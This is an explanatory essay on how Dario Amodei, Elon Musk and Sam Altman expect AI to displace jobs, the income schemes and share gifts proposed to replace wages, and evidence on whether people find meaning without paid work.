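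Amodei is less sure about what would replace wages. He suggests "a large universal basic income for everyone", but suspects it would be only a small part of the solution. He also imagines an economy run by AI systems, which would give people resources for whatever the systems judged worth rewarding, using standards ultimately derived from human values. Or the economy could run on Whuffie, a currency in a Cory Doctorow novel that measures a person's reputation. People's work might also remain worth paying for, for some reason economists haven't foreseen. He admits that all of these have "tons of possible problems". An obvious problem with the AI-run economy is that whoever sets the standards would control everyone else's income.

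### A harsher forecast

By January 2026 Amodei had become more worried. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes how people coped with earlier machines. About 250 years ago, 90% of Americans lived on farms. Better plows made farm workers more productive, then threshing machines took over parts of the job, and finally combine harvesters did nearly all of it. The workers moved to factories and later to offices. Amodei gives four reasons why he would "bet pretty strongly" against the same thing happening with AI.

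One is the speed of AI progress. Within two years, AI models went from struggling with a single line of code to writing nearly all the code for some engineers. Amodei concedes that speed alone would only make the transition more painful, because a labor market can recover from a fast shock.

His second and more serious reason is breadth. Entry-level work in finance, consulting and law requires similar abilities, so a graduate who loses a job in one field can normally try the others. AI is moving into all three at once, and it will probably also be good at whatever new jobs appear.

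Third, AI has been improving from the level of a mediocre worker to that of a very good one. It may therefore affect people of lower intellectual ability first, whatever their profession, and retraining can't easily help them. Amodei fears an "underclass" that is unemployed or very badly paid.

Finally, AI companies keep fixing weaknesses in their models. A widget machine that needs someone to load it leaves that person with a job, but when an AI model has a weakness, its developer collects examples and trains the next model on them.

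For these reasons, Amodei repeats his 2025 forecast that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He extends the range to five years because some companies will be slow to adopt AI. On comparative advantage, he now adds that even tiny transaction costs could make trade with people pointless. In the repair shop example, six seconds of AI time spent giving a worker instructions would cost almost as much as the worker's hourly wage. His case is strongest on the range of jobs AI could do and weakest on timing, because employers may not hand over a job as soon as a model can do it.

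Amodei wants better data on job losses, more philanthropy, and for AI customers to use the technology to do more with the same staff. He also suggests that companies made rich by AI might pay their employees "long after they are no longer providing economic value in the traditional sense". Anthropic could perhaps afford this, but such payments would not help people whose employers had gone bankrupt or school-leavers who had never been employed.

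For everyone else, Amodei proposes progressive taxes, either general or aimed at AI companies. He tells billionaires to support a good version, because otherwise they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". He also worries that if the economy no longer needs most people, they will lose much of their power over those who govern. He notes that John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of US GDP and that Musk's, at roughly $700 billion, was already a larger share.

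A tax on AI companies alone wouldn't provide much income per person. *UBI* (2025), a blog post, reported that Amodei suggested a "token tax" on AI companies, including Anthropic, in May 2025. In the January essay, he imagines AI companies, chipmakers and related firms taking in a combined $3 trillion a year. A 10% levy on that revenue would raise $300 billion, or about $1,100 per adult. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei also mentioned higher taxes on capital gains and said they could help finance a universal basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labor. Like Musk, he expects fast growth to make the payments possible, but he would have the government collect the money in taxes before distributing it.

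### Anthropic's plan for three levels of unemployment

With that essay, Anthropic (2026) published an *Economic Policy Framework* that matches policies to the US unemployment rate.

| Unemployment | Main measure | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| About 5%, with many people changing jobs | Investment accounts for everyone | Wage insurance, training grants, easier licensing, tax credits for firms that keep staff |
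| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance | Monthly relief for people whose benefits have run out, aid for hard-hit industries, rules on the pace of job losses |
| Above historical peaks | Lasting income support for much of the workforce | New taxes, and possibly basic income, public wealth funds or worker ownership |

The accounts come first because investments need time to grow. The government already puts money into accounts for some newborns, and Anthropic would extend them to young adults and workers in exposed occupations, then to all working-age adults. People could withdraw money to retrain or move. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the web page that accompanies the plan, noted that the accounts could hold only index funds and proposed letting them hold stakes in AI companies. Wage insurance is a temporary version of the top-up that Michael Strain prefers for people who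 have to take a worse-paid job. Anthropic acknowledges that the evidence for wage insurance is encouraging in the US and less so in Canada and Germany.

If unemployment reached 10%, unemployment benefits would automatically last longer in every state, without Congress having to act. Anthropic, which sells AI that can replace workers, would also support regulations and incentives that slow the rate at which firms replace people. These would have to apply to every company, since a firm that slowed down alone would lose business to its rivals.

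At the highest level, benefits would gradually move toward the same amount for everyone. Paying a former lawyer more than a former cleaner makes sense during six months of job hunting, but it is harder to defend after several years in which neither can find work. Anthropic lists taxes on capital gains, consumption and the use of AI as possible sources of the money, but says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for this level.

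So the plan is vaguest about the situation Amodei expects in the long run. US unemployment peaked at about 25% in the Great Depression, and if that is the peak Anthropic means, the plan also doesn't say what should change between 10% and 25%. The unemployment rate can mislead too, because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Anthropic recognizes this and wants governments to also watch wages, workforce participation and labor's share of income. It has committed $200 million of its own money to research on such policies and $150 million to a fellowship program.

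### Two gifts of shares

In October 2026 both men's companies offered the public some of their stock. On October 18, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The fund could give money to nonprofits or directly to particular groups, such as workers hurt by AI. Rao's *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* (2026) noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while opinion was turning against AI.

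The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 5% Fund Is Subject to Stockholder Approval* (2026) values the stake at about $48 billion, based on the price investors last paid. OpenAI had offered Washington the same 5% share, but Anthropic would own the fund itself. The board could add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in the company's value above an undisclosed baseline. If the value rose tenfold, the fund would own 15% of the company if each 50% rise is measured from the previous step, or 41% if each is measured from the original baseline. In late October, Anthropic still had not decided who would benefit or how it would govern the fund, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026).

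Musk's offer is simpler. On October 19 he promised every American child one share of SpaceX, and on November 25 he doubled the pledge to two (Berkowitz, 2026, *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America*). The shares go into Trump Accounts, the children's accounts that Anthropic also wants to expand. New Treasury rules opened these accounts to gifts of stock in September. SpaceX will issue one share per active account in December, and Musk will add one of his own in June 2027. Lin (2026), in *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'*, put the two shares at about $255 per child and nearly $18 billion in total, if all of the roughly 70 million accounts qualify. The shares SpaceX issues will dilute existing owners by about 0.5%, and Musk will keep about 82% of the votes.

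Families generally can't sell the shares for five years, or until the account's growth period ends, if that is sooner. That makes the gift a form of saving, though Musk has also said that there will be no poverty and "so no need to save money" (quoted in Knight, 2026, *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*). On Thanksgiving, Musk promised another share every year. At November's price, a child who received one each year for 18 years would have shares worth about $2,300.

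American employers pay about $43 billion a day in wages and benefits. Anthropic's fund equals about 27 hours of those payments, and the SpaceX gift equals about ten hours.

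## Would people still work, and would they find meaning without it?

Shares and checks could replace people's wages, but a job also gives people something to do that somebody else wants done. Altman, Musk and Amodei disagree about how much of that kind of work will remain.

### Frivolous jobs and optional jobs

Altman expects people to keep having jobs. According to GovAI's transcript of the 2022 seminar with William Gale, he said predictions that a technological revolution would leave no jobs had always been wrong, though he thought AI would change jobs more than any earlier technology. Markus Anderljung, in the audience, asked whether people would keep busy at things an AI could do just as well or offer something AI can't. Altman said they would do the first. He said the new jobs would seem frivolous to us, as many of today's would have seemed unimportant to people hundreds of years ago.

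He then gave a reason that fits the second answer better. People value a classic car or a work of art above a perfect replica because "it's real and someone made it". A machine can't win these buyers with a lower price, because they are paying for something a person made. Such jobs could therefore escape the collapse in the price of labor that Altman predicted in 2021. It is much less clear how many people could live on them, because art buyers tend to favor a few famous artists. Altman also counts on an unlimited desire for status. His example, in January 2022, was the trade in NFTs, digital certificates of ownership, and that market collapsed later that year.

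Musk told an investment forum in Washington in November 2025 that work would be optional in 10 to 20 years. Fortune reported that he compared having a job to growing vegetables in the backyard, which is harder than buying them but which some people enjoy. *Elon Musk says money might 'not even matter' in the future* (Fore, 2026) describes an interview released on September 26, 2026, in which Musk said robots could look after children, teach and care for elderly parents, and might produce more than people could ever consume.

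Three days later, at the White House, he sounded more like a conventional economist. In the exchange that Stanciuc reported, he said that whole buildings full of people once calculated bank interest by hand, and that nobody wants that work back. In *Elon Musk*, Hilotin (2026) took him to be arguing that AI would increase the demand for human labor.

He made the same argument to Tesla's shareholders on December 3. According to *特斯拉股东会实录* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news service Cailian Press (财联社), Musk said an Uber driver could manage a fleet of self-driving cars and a construction worker could lead a team of Optimus robots, Tesla's humanoids. He expected Tesla's workforce to grow considerably and thought AI tools would increase demand for good software engineers.

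These statements are compatible if people direct the machines for some years and the machines later need little direction. Events so far are consistent with a slow start. Although Musk said in January 2026 that AI could already do half or more of the jobs that don't involve physical work (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*), in July Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, saw no significant effect of AI on the American labor market. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, and Fortune (2026) reported that it had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often use Claude to automate.

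Robots will probably take longer. Musk told the shareholders that a robot is easy to demonstrate but very hard to get working reliably without an engineer beside it. Tesla hopes to make Optimus in volume by the last quarter of 2027, and eventually to produce a million a year at its factory in Fremont, California. Musk also predicts a billion humanoid robots no later than the next decade. Building that many in ten years would require a hundred production lines of Fremont's planned size, all running at full capacity from the start. Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Fortune that she shares Musk's view of where work is heading but doubts his dates, because robots are still expensive and highly specialized.

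Even so, the jobs Musk described to shareholders offer limited comfort. If one former driver can look after 20 cars, the other 19 will need different work unless the number of rides grows twentyfold. Tesla also plans to let private owners add their cars to its fleet, so a driver who became a fleet manager might earn money mainly by owning the cars, which would leave out drivers who can't afford a fleet. And demand for human labor can't keep rising once robots do the teaching, nursing and building, so by Musk's own timetable his reassurance holds for 10 to 20 years at most.

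Amodei is more pessimistic about the jobs that Altman expects to last. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he is somewhat uncertain about work that needs a human touch, but doubts there is enough of it to employ nearly everyone. He notes that many people already find AI more patient than a therapist, and that when his sister had medical problems during a pregnancy, she thought Claude had a better bedside manner than the people treating her. Altman's argument is therefore stronger for paintings than for nursing, because someone who buys a painting may care who made it, while a frightened patient may mostly want good answers and kindness, whoever provides them.

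### The contribution problem

At the same seminar, the economist Daniel Susskind raised what he calls the contribution problem. He argued that solidarity today rests on a feeling that everyone contributes to the economy through their work and taxes. Society expects people without jobs to look for work if they can. A universal income, or a universal stake in companies, could weaken that feeling because some people would receive shared money without paying in. Susskind said economists think a great deal about how to share income fairly, but too little about how to give everyone a chance to contribute and "to be seen to be contributing".

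Altman agreed strongly, saying that UBI was "only half the solution" and that universal basic meaning or fulfillment was equally important, or almost more so. He hoped AI would help people make art, games and immersive experiences, along with useful things for their communities, even if none of this looked like work as we know it. He also wanted huge numbers of people to help train AI and decide what values it should have, which he thought could be a grand challenge for humanity and could unite people.

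Most of that reply is about fulfillment, but Susskind was asking what other people think of you. A man who spends his days designing a game nobody plays may be content, and his neighbors may still feel they are supporting him. The grand challenge comes closer to an answer, because everyone has a stake in how AI behaves. But one of several billion contributors will find it hard to see what difference they made, and developers may need less human help as their models improve.

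Susskind's worry about resentment is likely to be most serious partway through automation, when, for example, half of adults still work and pay tax on their wages while the other half live on transfers. Workers could then resent the people their taxes support. This would be less of a problem if nobody had a job, because people couldn't accuse their neighbors of shirking. Paying for the transfers out of company shares, as Altman proposed, would help somewhat, since workers wouldn't see the money leave their own pay.

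### Amodei's argument that meaning survives

Amodei thinks meaning is the easier half of the problem and income the harder half. His argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) runs roughly as follows:

1. Most people are not the best in the world at anything, and this doesn't seem to bother them much.
2. People greatly enjoy things that have no economic value. Amodei mentions playing video games, swimming, walking and talking to friends.
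3. Meaning comes mostly from relationships with other people, and much less from economic labor.
4. People also want accomplishment and competition, but they can get these from a long, difficult project that nobody pays for and that an AI could do better.

He concludes that a task doesn't become meaningless just because an AI could do it better, and that people could live meaningful lives in an economy that no longer needed their labor. He adds that hunter-gatherers might have mistakenly thought a life like ours, without hunting, was pointless.

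The first premise is true, but it describes a world where people who aren't the best are still needed. The second-best plumber in town gets plenty of calls because the best one can only be in one house at a time. An AI that can run in millions of copies doesn't have that limit. Losing a bike race to a stranger is also quite different from learning that nobody has any use for what you do. Amodei partly acknowledges this, noting that people can still contribute today through comparative advantage and may draw meaning from the economic value they produce, but he doesn't think losing this would matter very much.

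The same doubt applies to the difficult projects he describes, which he compares to doing research, founding a company or trying to become a Hollywood actor. People do these things partly for the challenge, but a researcher also hopes to find something that others don't know, and an actor wants an audience. A chess player can enjoy a game while knowing that a computer plays better, but it would be harder to spend ten years looking for a cure that an AI could find in a few days.

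On the third premise, Anton Korinek, the economist who chaired the GovAI seminar, agrees that relationships matter most. He pointed Fortune to a Harvard study, begun in 1938, that found people get satisfaction from meaningful relationships. But most of those relationships now come from work, Korinek said, so a society without jobs would have to find other ways to form them. That practical problem may be solvable, since people also meet through churches, sports clubs and their children's schools. Parents and friends also need each other for reasons unrelated to the labor market, so a person who loses a job can still be needed.

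By January 2026 Amodei had put more weight on the transition. He still thought purpose didn't depend on being the best, and that people could find it in stories and projects they love. But he said society would have to break the link between producing economic value and feeling worthwhile, and "there is always the risk we don't handle it well". He also imagined people letting an AI watch everything they do and tell them what to do and say at every moment. They might lead good lives by most measures, but without freedom or pride in their accomplishments. His 2024 argument doesn't cover that case, because it depends on people choosing their own projects and doing the work themselves.

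### Musk's worry

Musk has put the problem more bluntly than the other two. At VivaTech in 2024 he asked whether your life has meaning if computers and robots can do everything better than you. His only answer was that there was perhaps still a role for humans, "in that we may give AI meaning".

He didn't explain the phrase, but his advice to young people in September 2026 suggests one reading. He recommended as broad an education as possible, in arts, sciences and engineering, because people will have to know what to ask the robots for. On that reading, people would contribute by telling machines what they want, which everyone could do because everyone wants something. But this would make them customers, and most people have never thought of being a customer as contributing.

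In January 2026, Musk warned on a podcast that a high income for everyone could come with social unrest. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that he wondered whether people would want a future in which they got everything they asked for, because "your job won't matter". Amodei also fears unrest, mostly over inequality. The unrest Musk describes could happen even if the money were shared perfectly, so larger checks would not prevent it.

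### What happens when people get work instead of cash

Simply comparing people with and without jobs can't settle this, because the unemployed are also poorer, and unhappy or unwell people may be more likely to lose their jobs. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) separated the effects of work from those of money with an experiment in refugee camps in Bangladesh. The country bars Rohingya refugees from formal employment, and restrictions on movement keep many from finding informal work in nearby towns. Many people in the camps have nothing to do, according to the paper.

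Hussam and colleagues randomly divided 745 men and women aged 18 to 45 into three groups. One group got a job carrying out surveys, the second got weekly cash of equal value without working, and the third served as a control. The job raised psychological and social well-being substantially more than the cash did. In the 2021 version of their paper, the researchers reported that cash alone did not improve well-being, even though each weekly payment was more than twice what recipients had in savings at the start. In the job group, 66% said they were willing to carry on for a while without pay.

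The experiment is good evidence that work can matter for reasons other than income, even to people who badly need the income. The survey work gave people a routine, a reason to talk to others and a sign that somebody wanted their help, but the experiment tested all of these together, so it doesn't show which part of the job helped. The setting also differs from the future that Musk describes. The refugees had lost their homes and could not travel freely, so a job may have done more for them than it would for someone with money, friends and a choice of hobbies.

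The 66% figure also gives Amodei some support. If people will do a job without pay, much of its value to them doesn't depend on the wage, and unpaid work might provide that value too. But the researchers actually wanted the survey answers, so volunteers who knew that a machine could collect the same answers in a second might not feel the same way about the task.

Research on retirement points to a different cause of the harm. *Changing Identity* (2014), by Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb, used a long-running German survey that asks the same people every year how satisfied they are with their lives. Unemployed people were less satisfied than people with jobs, but their satisfaction rose markedly when they retired. Average satisfaction hardly changed among people who retired from a job. Since the unemployed people still had no job after retiring, the three economists concluded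 that their satisfaction rose because their social category had changed. Society doesn't expect a pensioner to work, as it does an unemployed person of 60.

If that explanation is right, much of the misery of unemployment comes from breaking a social norm, and norms can change. Mass automation might change this one quickly, because it is hard to blame people for not having jobs that don't exist. The explanation also fits the finding that the benefits of the job in the camps were concentrated among men, since people may have expected men to provide for their families, though the experiment didn't test that.

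But retirement brings other relief. A new pensioner no longer has to apply for jobs or satisfy an employment office. Pensioners also tend to be respected for their past work, and a 22-year-old who has never had a job has none. For such a person, Susskind's problem would remain even after the stigma of unemployment had faded.

### Paying to keep people in work

If having a job is good for people in itself, a government could pay for jobs as well as incomes. One of the two ways Gale suggested at the 2022 seminar was a job guarantee, in which the government offers work to anyone who wants it. He thought this sounded good in theory but would be harder in practice, and that everything would depend on the wage. At $15 an hour, 10 million full-time guaranteed jobs would cost about $300 billion a year in wages alone. A 10% levy on the AI revenue that Amodei imagines would just cover that, but only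 about 6% of the American workforce would have one of these jobs.

Gale's other idea was a wage subsidy, which he described as essentially a UBI for people who work. Someone earning $10 an hour might get another $20 from the government. He favored combining such a subsidy with a basic income, partly because the American welfare system does little for poor people without jobs. He was warier of attaching a job requirement to the basic income, which he called "a little more Orwellian".

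A subsidy that multiplies wages stops working when wages collapse. If competition from AI pushed the $10 wage down to $1, the same formula would give the worker $3 an hour. The government could promise $30 an hour instead, but it would then pay $29 of that, and the subsidy would become a job guarantee run by private employers. Gale said that if labor income went all the way to zero, "that's just a totally different world".

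According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, Anthropic's June 2026 framework would respond to record unemployment partly with public investment in jobs where dealing with another person is a large part of the service, such as care and teaching, so that people who want a job can still get one. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) says that "there is dignity in work" and that financial support is necessary but not sufficient. It focuses on money because that problem is more tractable. The summary in *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that society should keep looking for ways to maintain full employment, but that people may eventually work far less.

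This is the closest any of the three leaders' companies has come to asking governments to preserve work for its own sake. None of the leaders has made that case in his main essays and speeches on the subject. Amodei wants people to stop tying their worth to their economic value, which is almost the opposite. Altman hopes new activities will appear without protection for the old ones. Musk wants robots to do the childcare, teaching and elder care that Anthropic's plan would presumably pay people to do.

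Whether such jobs would make people feel needed depends on whether the people they serve want a human. If an elderly woman prefers a human visitor to a robot, they both know the visitor is giving her something a machine can't. But if she would rather have the robot, the visitor will probably notice that the government is paying for the visits mainly for the visitor's own benefit.
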